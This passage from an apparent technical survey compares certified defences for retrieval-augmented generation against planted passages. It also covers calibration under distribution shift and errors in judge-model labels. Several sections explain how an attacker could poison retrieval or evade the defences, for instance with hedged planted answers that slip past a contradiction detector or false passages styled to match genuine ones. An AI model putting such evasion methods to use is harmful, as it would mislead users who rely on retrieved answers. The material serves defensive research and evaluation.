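| RealtimeQA short answers, keywords | 71% | 38% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA short answers, decoding | 62% | 37% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61% | 26% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 62% | 29% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies, keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies, decoding, η = 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 (sampled) | 70.6 | 38.8 (sampled) |
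| Biographies, decoding, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

The proof covers nearly all the queries that the system answers correctly on multiple-choice questions, and between about 40% and 70% on short-answer questions. Multiple choice is easier to certify because differently worded answers count as votes for the same option, and the attacker can add votes only to a fixed list of options.

These figures fall as the attacker plants more passages. With three planted passages out of ten, certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was above 50%, but with five it was zero. Modification is harder to withstand than injection. When the attacker could rewrite any one passage, Mistral's certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on multiple choice and from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA short answers with keywords. On RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the study, had certified accuracies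 of 70% for multiple choice and 38% for short answers, close to those of the smaller models. This suggests that the number of passages with usable evidence limits the result at least as much as the model does, though all three models are now old.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary pipeline to answer a query. Each call processes a single passage, so ten separate calls do not take ten times as long. The certification procedure can take much longer, since it has to generate every answer an attacker could cause.

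A developer runs that procedure before deployment, on passages known to be genuine and queries with reference answers. A live system has neither, so certified accuracy evaluates the defence but does not guarantee any particular answer a user receives. A live system that uses a majority vote could run a weaker check. Suppose the votes from ten passages, at most one of which is planted, split 7 to 3. Replacing one vote changes the lead by at most two, so the same option would have won without the attack. The user would know that a single planted passage did not decide the answer, but not that the answer is correct.

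### Finding a consistent majority

RobustRAG loses information because it compresses each passage into a vote, a few keywords or a set of probabilities. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the separate answer from each document only to decide which documents to trust. The generator then reads the full text of the trusted documents together.

The system again answers the query from each document separately and discards documents that lead to "I don't know". An entailment model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then builds a graph with one node per document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. In Shen and colleagues'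 example, documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 5, so the system keeps 1, 2 and 3.

This use of rank assumes that attackers find it harder to get a document to the top of the list than to the bottom. In this version, rank only breaks ties, so a large group of consistent low-ranked documents still beats a smaller group of high-ranked ones.

Suppose the contradiction detector is perfect and fewer than half of the documents are planted. The genuine documents agree with each other, so they form a consistent set. Any consistent set that includes a planted document must exclude all the genuine ones, so it contains fewer than half of the documents. The largest consistent set therefore consists of exactly the genuine documents.

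"Perfect" here combines two strong conditions. First, all genuine documents must agree with each other, which fails for ambiguous questions and for sources such as the two Wikipedia versions that give 40,625 and 40,627 coronavirus cases. Second, fewer than half of the *relevant* documents can be planted. Shen and colleagues found that on average only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, and 31% for Natural Questions. With about three relevant documents out of ten, the proof would cover two planted documents instead of four. The shortage of relevant documents probably also explains much of RobustRAG's low certified accuracy on short answers.

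### When the contradiction detector makes mistakes

Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect detector. It assumes that at most a fifth of the k documents are planted, which leaves m genuine ones. The detector may wrongly report a contradiction between two genuine answers with probability ε₁, and may miss one between a genuine and a planted answer with probability ε₂. For a constant μ below 1/2, the theorem requires roughly

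ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / (e × m),

where e is about 2.718. The probability that a planted document gets into the chosen set then falls exponentially as k grows.

With 20 documents, four of them planted, and μ = 1/4, the detector may report false contradictions for at most 1.6% of genuine pairs and miss up to about 25% of real contradictions. The entailment model that Shen and colleagues use is 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Short answers to the same question may be easier to compare than the benchmark sentences, but these figures do not establish that the detector meets the limits. The limit on ε₁ also tightens as the number of documents grows, but the theorem applies only when k is large enough.

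The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of documents. In the same example, with ε₁ at its limit, one of the two terms in the proof's bound on the failure probability is already 0.54. The true probability is probably much lower. Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with a false-contradiction rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. The chance of selecting a planted document stayed near zero with up to about three planted documents out of 10, or seven out of 20.

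The proof and the simulation both assume that the detector's errors are independent, which is hard to justify against an attacker. If the detector misses each contradiction with probability 0.2 and its errors are independent, a planted answer gets past all nine genuine answers about once in two million attempts. But if the attacker finds a wording that confuses the detector, the detector may miss all nine contradictions together, and the planted answer could get through once in five attempts or more often.

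Shen and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, in which the planted document leads to a hedged answer that includes both the correct option and an incorrect one. The detector rarely treats such an answer as a contradiction. When the planted document ranked first of 50, it got into the chosen set for 72% of queries, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the generator usually chose the correct option when it read the documents together. This result is reassuring about that attack, but the proof was supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

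Another experiment suggests that contradiction detection is only part of what protects the system. Shen and colleagues reversed half of the detector's decisions at random, which makes the graph random too. With ten documents and one attack, Mistral-7B still answered 51–55% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 60–68% with the detector intact and 12–49% with no defence. Some of the protection presumably comes from simply discarding documents, since a random selection often leaves out the planted one.

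Finding the largest consistent set takes exponential time, so for longer lists the system draws small random samples of documents, favouring high-ranked ones, and looks for consistency among the resulting answers. In the paper's worked example, planted documents have 10% of the total weight and each sample contains two documents, so on average 81% of samples contain no planted documents. Twenty samples then keep the failure probability to about 2%, provided the method tolerates contamination in up to half of them, which requires the perfect detector. The theorem for an imperfect detector allows contamination in only a fifth of the samples, and the same calculation would then require about 19,000 samples, far too many for the exact search.

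### A proof about embeddings

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also selects a consistent group of passages, but it compares embeddings instead of answers. With eight retrieved passages, the system forms all 56 subsets of three and represents each subset by joining its three embeddings into one long vector. It then looks for the subset whose vector can serve as the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the 56 vectors. It averages the three embeddings in that subset, giving more weight to passages similar to the query, and passes the result to the generator. For generators that accept only text, another model first turns this average into words.

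The method needs more than half of the subsets to be free of planted passages. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 subsets of three are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the condition fails. Some of the paper's experiments exceed this limit. With 20 passages, four of them planted, 560 of the 1,140 subsets of three are clean, just under half. The proof does not cover the results reported for those experiments, though they may still be good.

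The theorem bounds the angle between the vectors selected before and after the attack. If a large enough ball around the original vector still contains a majority of subsets after any permitted attack, it must overlap the new majority ball, so the two centres cannot be far apart.

The theorem does not bound the answer, because a small change in input can change a language model's answer, and the theorem assumes nothing about the model that would prevent this. The bound also does not apply directly to the vector that the generator receives, because the system averages the embeddings after selecting the subset. Tan and colleagues' results on answers, such as the 1% attack success rate that they highlight, are measurements against four known attacks.

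The bounds are also loose. The average certified angles under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees), depending on the model, dataset and attack. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart normally have nothing in common, so a bound above 90 degrees allows the attacker to replace the selected meaning completely.

The paper states in its main text that the method does not need planted and genuine passages to have clearly different embeddings, but in an appendix it assumes this separation and explains that no method based on geometry can guarantee a clean selection without it. Both can be true, because the bound on the angle requires only a clean majority, while the claim that the system selects genuine passages also requires the separation. An attacker who writes a false passage in the style of the genuine ones is trying to remove that separation.

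When there are more than 200 subsets, the system examines a random sample of 200 to save time. Tan and colleagues prove that the radius from such a sample is unlikely to be larger than the true one. However, a certificate requires assurance that the radius is not too small, because a radius that is too small understates how far the attacker can move the result. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this without further assumptions, and rely on experiments in which the sampled and full results usually differed by less than 3%.

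Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, take a similar approach using the internal states of a separate open model. They prove that their filter recovers a context free of planted documents if the planted documents are a minority and their internal representations are far enough from those of the genuine documents. They state that not every false document will meet this distance condition. Their analysis does not include the generator either, so the proof covers only the generator's input.

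### Comparing the three defences

Of the three defences, only RobustRAG certifies the answers to individual queries, and its proof assumes nothing about the content of the planted text. The accuracy changes in the table come from each paper's own tests on questions with short answers, so they involve different models, datasets and scoring rules.

| | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
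| What the proof bounds | Lowest answer quality on a test query | Chance that a planted document reaches the generator | Movement of the selected embedding |
| Assumption about the planted text | None | The detector catches most contradictions, with independent errors | None for the bound, but separation for a clean selection |
| Budget | One in ten in the main tests | A fifth, or just under half with a perfect detector | One in eight with subsets of three |
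| Change in accuracy without an attack | Gain of 3 points to loss of 9 | Gain of 6 points to loss of 1 | Loss of 1 to 14 points |

Shen and colleagues compared the keyword version of RobustRAG with their own system, ReliabilityRAG, on the same queries. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, an ordinary pipeline answered 77% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, ReliabilityRAG 76% and RobustRAG 71%. The difference was much larger for biographies, because a list of keywords can't hold all the information in a paragraph. RobustRAG scored 61.2 on these, compared with 80.1 for ReliabilityRAG and 81.0 for the ordinary pipeline.

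Tan and colleagues also tested RobustRAG, and whether it was more accurate than PRA-RAG depended on the generator. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was more accurate on all three datasets, with and without an attack. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG was more accurate in every case. PRA-RAG had the lower attack success rate throughout, but a lower rate does not always mean more correct answers, because a system that replies "I don't know" also prevents the attacker's answer from appearing.

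A team that writes long reports from web searches would probably prefer ReliabilityRAG, because it preserves the quality of the text and resisted the attacks in its tests. Of the three, only RobustRAG offers a guarantee against attacks nobody has invented yet, and that guarantee covers perhaps a third of short-answer queries.

All three defences act after retrieval and fail if too many planted passages are retrieved. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding a defence at the retrieval stage, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes one, with a condition under which it is provably robust. *SMSR* (2026) applies the idea of a bounded number of corrupted items to an AI agent's stored memory, where a malicious entry from one session could affect later users.

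### Combining a proof with calibration

If the fraudster's refund page is the only planted passage in the top ten, a RobustRAG proof still holds for every certified query, whatever the page contains. No amount of calibration data from March could establish this, because the page did not come from the March distribution. The next section covers how calibrated systems behave when someone corrupts their documents.

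Calibration, however, can bound an error rate on future queries, which a set of individual proofs cannot. It also counts every kind of mistake, including a misplaced chunk boundary or an invented disease in a patient history. It works with pipelines that read all their passages together, whereas RobustRAG's proofs require a pipeline that processes passages separately.

A team could combine the two by treating certification as the outcome to calibrate. It would draw queries at random from its log, run the RobustRAG procedure on each, and assign a loss of 1 to every query without a proof. If 38 of 100 queries had a proof, the exact binomial bound at delta = 0.1 would support a claim that at least 31% of future queries get a correct answer under any single planted passage. The attacker could choose which queries to target, since each proof covers every attack within the budget. Only the queries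 and the genuine documents would have to be exchangeable. The team would need reference answers for all 100 queries and a copy of the document collection that it knows is clean.

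## Stress tests that break the assumptions

A calibrated certificate describes a pipeline and its queries as they were when the team collected the calibration data, but both can change after deployment. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that their factuality guarantee may fail if the inputs change drastically, and several later studies have measured how far results fall short of the target after such a change.

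### How a deployed pipeline changes

| Change | Example | What the calibration data no longer represent |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Customers start asking about a new product | The mix of queries |
| New model or prompt | The provider replaces the language model | The answers to the same queries, and their scores |
| Updated documents | A new warranty policy replaces the old one | The retrieved passages, and sometimes the correct answer |
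| Misleading text | A planted page gives a false refund address | How often a high-scoring answer is wrong |

Each of these changes breaks exchangeability, and also the stronger assumption of independent draws from one distribution. New topics are the easiest to handle. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of queries changes but the chance of an error on any particular query does not. The old labels are then still correct, and a team can give more weight to the calibration queries that resemble the new ones. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of search terms related to Covid-19, whose frequency rose and fell sharply during the pandemic.

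A new model, an updated document or a misleading passage can change the answer to the same query. Reweighting the queries cannot correct for this, because the old label may be wrong for the new answer.

### Filtering claims with the wrong calibration data

Chen and colleagues ran three such tests on conformal claim filtering, which deletes every claim that scores below a calibrated threshold. In the first, Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, and they compared a calibration set of 50 queries answered by the same model with a set of 50 examples that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study.

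With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on mathematics problems. With some entailment scorers, the share still met the target, but the filter removed many more true claims. These scorers were also not consistently robust when a Llama or SmolLM2 model wrote the answers.

Small shortfalls in this test could be due to chance. With 50 calibration examples and a 90% target, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four points, even without any shift. The labels may also have contributed, because people labelled the GPT-4 claims and a language model labelled the others.

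The second test changed the answers instead. The language model gpt-5-nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer as plausible falsehoods. The researchers kept a false claim only if the model judged that it might have produced the claim itself. As the share of rewritten claims rose, the proportion of answers free of false claims fell sharply, to below the target. Setting a very high target raised this proportion but removed most of the true claims.

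Even the 10% rate is demanding because it adds one false claim to an answer that had ten true ones, so the filter has to catch a well-disguised error in almost every answer. The scorers missed many of these errors even though they had the correct reference text.

One remedy is to include such claims in the calibration data. In the third test, the researchers replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test answers and varied the replacement rate in the calibration answers. At a calibration rate of 10%, the filter still fell far short of its target. At 25% or 50%, it met the target, but many more answers came out empty.

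The threshold rule causes the empty answers. If most calibration answers contain a planted falsehood that scores around 0.90, the filter has to delete nearly everything below 0.90, including most of the true claims. Developers also rarely know how many false claims to expect, and the guarantee fails if they guess too low. If they guess too high, the filter empties more answers than necessary.

All three tests assume perfect retrieval, meaning the generator always receives a text sufficient to answer the query. The false claims were also added directly to the answers, not to the documents. In a real pipeline, a planted passage could mislead both the generator and the scorer. The scorer would probably rate a false claim highly if it found that claim in the passage, so the results could be worse than these.

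### Evidence sets on a second dataset

Jenkins and Cardei's evidence sets met their coverage targets on VitaminC but not on FEVER, another fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The researchers calibrated new thresholds on 1,500 FEVER claims and tested them on 1,500 others.

| Target coverage for each side | Support coverage | Refutation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.4% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
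| 80% | 74.7% | 67.3% |

The largest shortfall is 12.7 points. About 500 test claims had evidence on each side, so sampling error would normally explain no more than about five points. A likelier cause is that the researchers took the claims in file order, so the calibration and test sets may have covered different Wikipedia pages. When they shuffled the claims and repeated the test five times, average coverage at the 90% target rose to 88.6% for support and 83.6% for refutation. Random draws from a single pool would have met the target on average, so the remaining gap suggests that the calibration and test claims still came from different parts of the dataset, as they did for VitaminC.

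Jenkins and Cardei also applied each dataset's threshold to the other dataset without recalibrating. With a 90% target, the VitaminC threshold requires a support probability of at least 8.2%, and the FEVER threshold requires at least 59.5%. The lenient VitaminC threshold reached 93.5% support coverage on FEVER, but the strict FEVER threshold reached only 77.9% on VitaminC. A team that had tested only the VitaminC threshold on FEVER might have concluded that its certificate transfers well.

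Distracting passages did little harm. Adding six passages that shared words with the claim, instead of six random ones, left support coverage at 92.1% and increased the average support set from 3.26 to 3.58 passages. Coverage cannot fall in this test, because the method scores each passage separately and the true evidence stays in the pool. But a distractor can displace the evidence in a pipeline that retrieves a fixed number of passages.

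In the small live pilot described earlier, the support sets covered 17 of the 18 claims that had a supporting passage, but with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. The refutation sets covered 35 of 36. The system also labelled more than half of the claims without a supporting passage as "supported". The coverage guarantee does not apply to these verdicts, though a hurried reader would look at them first.

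### Moving a threshold to harder data

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested thresholds set on one dataset and applied to another, with a 10% target for the error rate among accepted answers. Two of the three transfers involved extracting names from text, with thresholds set on news articles and applied to social media posts or Wikipedia. The third was from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. None of the systems used retrieval. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 runs across the models, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing.

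These failures are weaker evidence about certificates than their number suggests. The average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so by the abstention floor derived earlier, even a pipeline with a perfect confidence score would have to withhold at least a third of its answers to meet the 10% target. In the study's main results, no name-extraction or question-answering configuration received a certificate at that target even on its own dataset, so the thresholds probably had no valid certificate before they were transferred.

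The study also tested online adjustment, which changes the threshold as labels arrive. The usual version makes the system stricter after an error and slightly more lenient after a success. With a 10% target, one error moves the threshold nine times as far as one success, so the movements balance when 10% of the outcomes are errors.

Online adjustment also missed the target in 14 of the 16 runs, at all seven step sizes tested. However, the study's printed rule moves the threshold in the wrong direction. It sets

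new threshold = old threshold + γ × (alpha − loss),

where γ is the step size, and the system answers when its confidence reaches the threshold. A wrong answer therefore lowers the threshold, and the system answers more readily afterwards. The results suggest that the experiment used the rule as printed. In eight of the 16 runs the system answered about 90% of the queries or more, with error rates within about two points of those for never abstaining.

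Reversing the sign would not fully solve the problem. The study counts an abstention as a loss of zero, so the rule controls errors as a share of all queries. If the system answers half of the queries and 10% of all queries get a wrong answer, 20% of the answers are wrong. The study does report that, under gradual change, online adjustment cut the number of configurations that missed the target from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25. Those figures come from its original run, and the printed rule makes them hard to interpret.

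A third approach, a monitor with full feedback, releases an answer only at a threshold where the upper bound on the risk meets the target. Like Khosravi and Huo's method, it needs labels for withheld answers as well as given ones. It certified none of the 16 transfers, so it avoided every violation by answering nothing. On an easier task, extracting structured records, one model with the monitor answered 65% of the queries without an error.

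The study argues that full feedback is essential. If a system sees labels only for the answers it gives, an adversary can make its first answer wrong, which puts its observed error rate at 100%. But the same adversary could defeat the full-feedback monitor, which also has to release its first answer before seeing the label. The monitor's guarantee applies to the average risk of all past queries that score above a threshold, including those whose answers it withheld, rather than to the observed error rate.

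### Errors in the document collection

None of these tests put false statements into the documents. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) did so systematically, although they measured accuracy without certifying anything. They turned each question in the exam benchmark MMLU into a short reference article that gave the correct answer. A language model then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity.

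The researchers tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions, with five retrieved passages per question. In most conditions, the retriever could fetch only one kind of document. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severity levels where they apply.

| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
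| None | 78.6 | 77.1 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Correct answer replaced by a wrong one | 74.7 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction added | 89.2 | 65.0 | 51.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Errors in numbers | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Uninformative filler | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 91.3 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

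A team that calibrated on clean documents would have found all five models almost equally safe. With clean documents, Llama made about 10 errors on 700 questions, which would support a certified error rate of about 2.2% at delta = 0.1. When the documents gave wrong answers, it was wrong 73% of the time. Accuracy without retrieval did not predict robustness either. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly without retrieval than Opus 4.6 did, but was wrong on 70% of the questions under this corruption, compared with 25% for Opus.

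Yang and colleagues conclude that off-topic content does little damage, but the off-topic text they used may have been too informative to test this. Llama answered 42% of the questions from memory and 94% when given documents that were supposed to contain nothing useful, so the answer must often have still been in them.

The figures also poorly predict results on any real document collection. Each false article directly addressed a test question, and the single-corruption conditions had no clean version to retrieve. A worst-case proof like RobustRAG's would not help in those conditions, because it needs most of the relevant passages to be genuine. In the mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved passages were corrupted, but the models still answered 75–95% of the questions correctly.

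### Reweighting the calibration data

When only the mix of queries has changed, a team can correct for it by weighting the calibration examples. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration queries concern billing and 20 concern repairs, but future queries will be split evenly. Each billing query gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each repair query gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The split conformal rule then finds its threshold from the weighted scores. The cost is a smaller effective sample size,

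(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 100² / 156.25 = 64,

so the 100 examples are worth about as much as 64 unweighted ones.

Real queries seldom fall into such clear topics. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert queries to embeddings and train a classifier to distinguish the calibration queries from a batch of new ones. Calibration queries that the classifier classifies as new get high weights. The method requires a batch of new queries but no labels for them.

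A large shift can also make the system return every candidate. The standard method weights the new query along with the calibration queries, and it treats the new query's unknown score as infinite. If the new query's weight is very large, the threshold becomes infinite. Lin and colleagues instead set that weight to the largest weight of any calibration query.

One study tested ordinary and reweighted conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions without retrieval. It calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell short on more than half of the pairs for several models. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and reduced the shortfalls, but did not remove them all. It also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

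The theorem guarantees the target coverage minus a gap that depends on how much the scores differ between the old and new queries. A team cannot calculate this gap without labels for the new queries, so the theorem shows when the method should work but does not give a buyer a number to rely on.

### Calibrating by group

Cherian and colleagues' group-wise thresholds can protect against a shift without any data on the new queries. If a filter meets its 90% target for billing queries and repair queries separately, it meets the target for any mix of the two. More generally, their guarantee holds under any reweighting of the queries by a function from a class the team declares in advance. The team needs labelled examples from every group, and the guarantee does not cover a new kind of query or a change within a group. Noh et al. (2026) also calibrate by group in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal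 Inference for Reliable LLM Response*.

Jenkins and Cardei tried a simple version on FEVER, grouping claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page title. Support coverage rose from 91.4% to 94.6% at the 95% target and from 83.3% to 86.9% at the 90% target. They chose this fix after seeing the shortfall, and it did not address refutation. Some of the gain may come from rounding, because with only 30 calibration claims in a group, the conformal rule rounds a 95% target up to 30/31, or 96.8%.

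### Following a stream of queries

Hu and colleagues' method, CoFact, reweights the calibration data for claim filtering as prompts change. After each new prompt, it updates its estimate of how the current prompts differ from the calibration prompts. It combines estimators that learn over periods of different lengths so it can follow both sudden and slow changes, and it needs no labels for the new answers.

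The table shows results for a gradual shift over 2,000 prompts, with a 90% target. The ordinary method is from Mohri and Hashimoto, and the group-wise method is from Cherian and colleagues.

| Method | Medical answers without false claims | Claims kept | Biographies without false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Group-wise | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
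| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

CoFact came closest to the target on both datasets. The group-wise method's 72.4% is surprisingly low, given that the ordinary method reached 88.4% under the same shift. Part of that failure may come from how the researchers fitted the group-wise method to this dataset.

Hu and colleagues also tested CoFact on WildChat+, a dataset they built from real users' chatbot prompts. They calibrated on the earlier half and replayed the later half in order. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close to it after about step 150, while the ordinary method stayed below the target. This test is closer to live traffic than the others, but they ran it offline and without retrieval. In a live system, users would have received the early answers before the method had adapted.

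The theorem has a similar limit. It bounds the difference between the target and the average error rate over the whole period, so the error rate can still be high in a particular week. The bound shrinks as the numbers of prompts and calibration examples grow. The theorem also assumes that a claim's label never changes for a given prompt and response. A new warranty policy that makes an old claim false would violate this assumption, but a new model could satisfy it if its responses resembled some of those in the calibration set.

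### Using new labels

Online adjustment can respond to any of these changes, including a new model or a corrupted document, because it reacts to errors directly. It needs correct labels soon after the answers. A hospital might have these labels if staff check every answer, but a public chatbot usually would not. The method also reacts only after errors occur. *Beyond Reactivity* (2026) adds a detector that estimates the size of a shift, and reports that coverage recovers more than 2.5 times as fast after an abrupt change.

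| Response | Extra information it needs | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Wider bound, as in C-RAG | An assumed limit on how far the queries will shift | Changes to the model or documents |
| Reweighting | A batch of new queries, without labels | Changes in the correct answer to a query |
| Group-wise calibration | Groups chosen in advance, with labels for each | New kinds of query |
| CoFact | A stream of new prompts and responses, without labels | Changes in whether a given claim is true |
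| Online adjustment | A steady supply of new labels | Errors made before it adapts |
| Fresh calibration | A new labelled sample from current use | Changes after the sample |

Fresh calibration is the only one of these that restores the original certificate after any kind of change. Jenkins and Cardei point out that the calculation is trivial, so the work is in the labeling. A team can reduce the labeling by first checking whether anything has changed. Suppose it labels 50 randomly chosen answers each week from a system certified at 10%. If the error rate is still 10%, ten or more errors will turn up in only about 2.5% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 30%, this will happen in about 96% of weeks, and the team will know that it needs a new calibration set.

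## Checking the correctness labels behind a certificate

Fresh calibration needs fresh labels, and people label slowly. Many of the studies above therefore use a judge model to decide which answers are correct, or a fixed rule such as similarity to a reference answer. A certificate then bounds the labelled error rate, which is related to the true one by

true error rate = labelled error rate + wrong answers passed − correct answers failed,

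with each term measured as a share of all queries. Suppose a certificate holds the judged error rate to 10%, but the judge passes wrong answers on 5% of queries. The true error rate can then be as high as 15%. A judge that misses one wrong answer in three is bad enough to cause this.

Collecting more judge labels does not correct the judge's errors. If the judge passes 9,000 of 10,000 answers, the exact binomial upper bound on the judged error rate is a tight 10.4% at delta = 0.1, but the true error rate could still be 15%.

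### Three rules for a correct answer

As reported earlier, retrieval appeared to help Llama-3.1-8B under *BalanceRAG*'s default similarity rule but to harm it under a judge model. The judge, Qwen3-14B, labels each answer correct, partial or incorrect, and partial answers count as correct. *BalanceRAG* also tests an entailment rule, which requires the answer and the reference to imply each other. The table gives error rates on TriviaQA for four models, first without retrieval and then with it.

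| Model | Similarity | Entailment | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% → 21.3% | 37.8% → 25.9% | 26.2% → 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% → 14.8% | 23.5% → 19.8% | 12.8% → 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4% → 15.6% | 37.2% → 18.8% | 28.9% → 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0% → 13.0% | 23.5% → 14.5% | 19.2% → 25.2% |

Retrieval helps all four models under the similarity and entailment rules, but it appears to harm two of them under the judge. The choice of rule also affects how many queries a system can answer. If Llama-3.1-8B always retrieves and the target is 15%, it meets the target without abstaining under the similarity rule. It would have to withhold at least 6% of its answers under the entailment rule and 14% under the judge, by the abstention floor derived earlier.

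Recalibrating *BalanceRAG* to each rule kept its error rate near or below the target, but this does not show which labels are right. All three rules are automatic, so someone would have to read a sample of the disputed answers to find out. The judge's verdict on retrieval is particularly odd, because the judge accepts partial answers, which should make it lenient.

### Comparing a judge with people

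Chen and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-5-nano, against two graduate students, who independently labelled 200 claims from the FActScore biographies as factual or not. The judge agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge performs on par with an individual annotator.

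That seems fair, but it is not very reassuring for a certificate with a 90% or 95% target. Whenever the two students disagreed, one of them was wrong, so at least one student must have mislabelled 13.5% or more of the claims. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. If 80% of the claims were true, two people who each marked a random 80% as true would agree on 68% of them.

An agreement rate also doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. Accepting false claims makes the certificate too optimistic, while rejecting true ones makes it too cautious. A team should count the two errors separately for every kind of question it certifies, preferably against labels that its annotators have agreed on through discussion. Chen and colleagues checked the judge only on biographies, but the same judge also labelled claims about mathematics problems and search queries.

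### Correcting the judge's average

Once a team has some human labels, it can use them to correct the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions. If 1 stands for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy is

judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge label) on the human-labelled answers.

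The judge's average is off by the judge's mean error, and the human-labelled answers provide an unbiased estimate of that error. The method therefore needs no assumption about how accurate the judge is.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. People label 200 other answers from the same pipeline, and the judge turns out to have wrongly passed 12 of them and wrongly failed 4. The mean correction is (4 − 12)/200 = −4%, so the estimated accuracy is 86%. The 95% margin is

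1.96 × √( 0.0784/200 + 0.09/10,000 ) = 3.9 points,

where 0.0784 is the variance of the differences between the human and judge labels, and 0.09 is the variance of the judge's labels. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

The team could also ignore the judge. If the judge passed 180 of the 200 answers, then 180 − 12 + 4 = 172 were correct, which is again 86%. The table compares the options, using the normal approximation throughout.

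| Labels used | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval | Upper bound on the error rate, delta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the judge | 90% | 89.4–90.6% | 10.4% |
| 200 from people | 86% | 81.2–90.8% | 17.1% |
| Both | 86% | 82.1–89.9% | 16.6% |

The interval from the judge alone is by far the narrowest, but it is centred on the wrong value. Combining the judge's labels with the human labels reduces the margin of error from 4.8 points to 3.9, about as much as 100 extra human labels would.

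These intervals hold only approximately, because they rely on the central limit theorem. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give wider intervals that hold at any sample size, by bounding the correction and the judge's average separately and dividing the failure probability between them. With only 200 human labels, a team that needs a strict certificate would probably do better with the exact binomial bound on the human labels alone, which is 17.7% here.

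A poor judge can make the combined interval wider than the one from human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula whose main term is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, minus the square of the mean correction. For a pipeline that is 86% accurate, the judge no longer narrows the interval once it disagrees with people on more than about 12% of answers. A judge that disagreed on 23%, as gpt-5-nano did with the students, would give a margin of about 6.7 points, compared with 4.8 from human labels alone.

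*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge a weight λ. The estimate becomes the human average plus λ times the difference between the judge's average on all answers and its average on the human-labelled ones. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original method. PPI++ chooses λ from the data, so the result is essentially never worse than either. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7 and the margin falls slightly, to 3.7 points.

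The correction is valid only if the human-labelled answers are a random sample of the answers in question. A team that sends only suspicious answers to its annotators will measure the wrong mean error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction, so the team cannot tune the judge's prompt on the same 200 answers.

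### ARES

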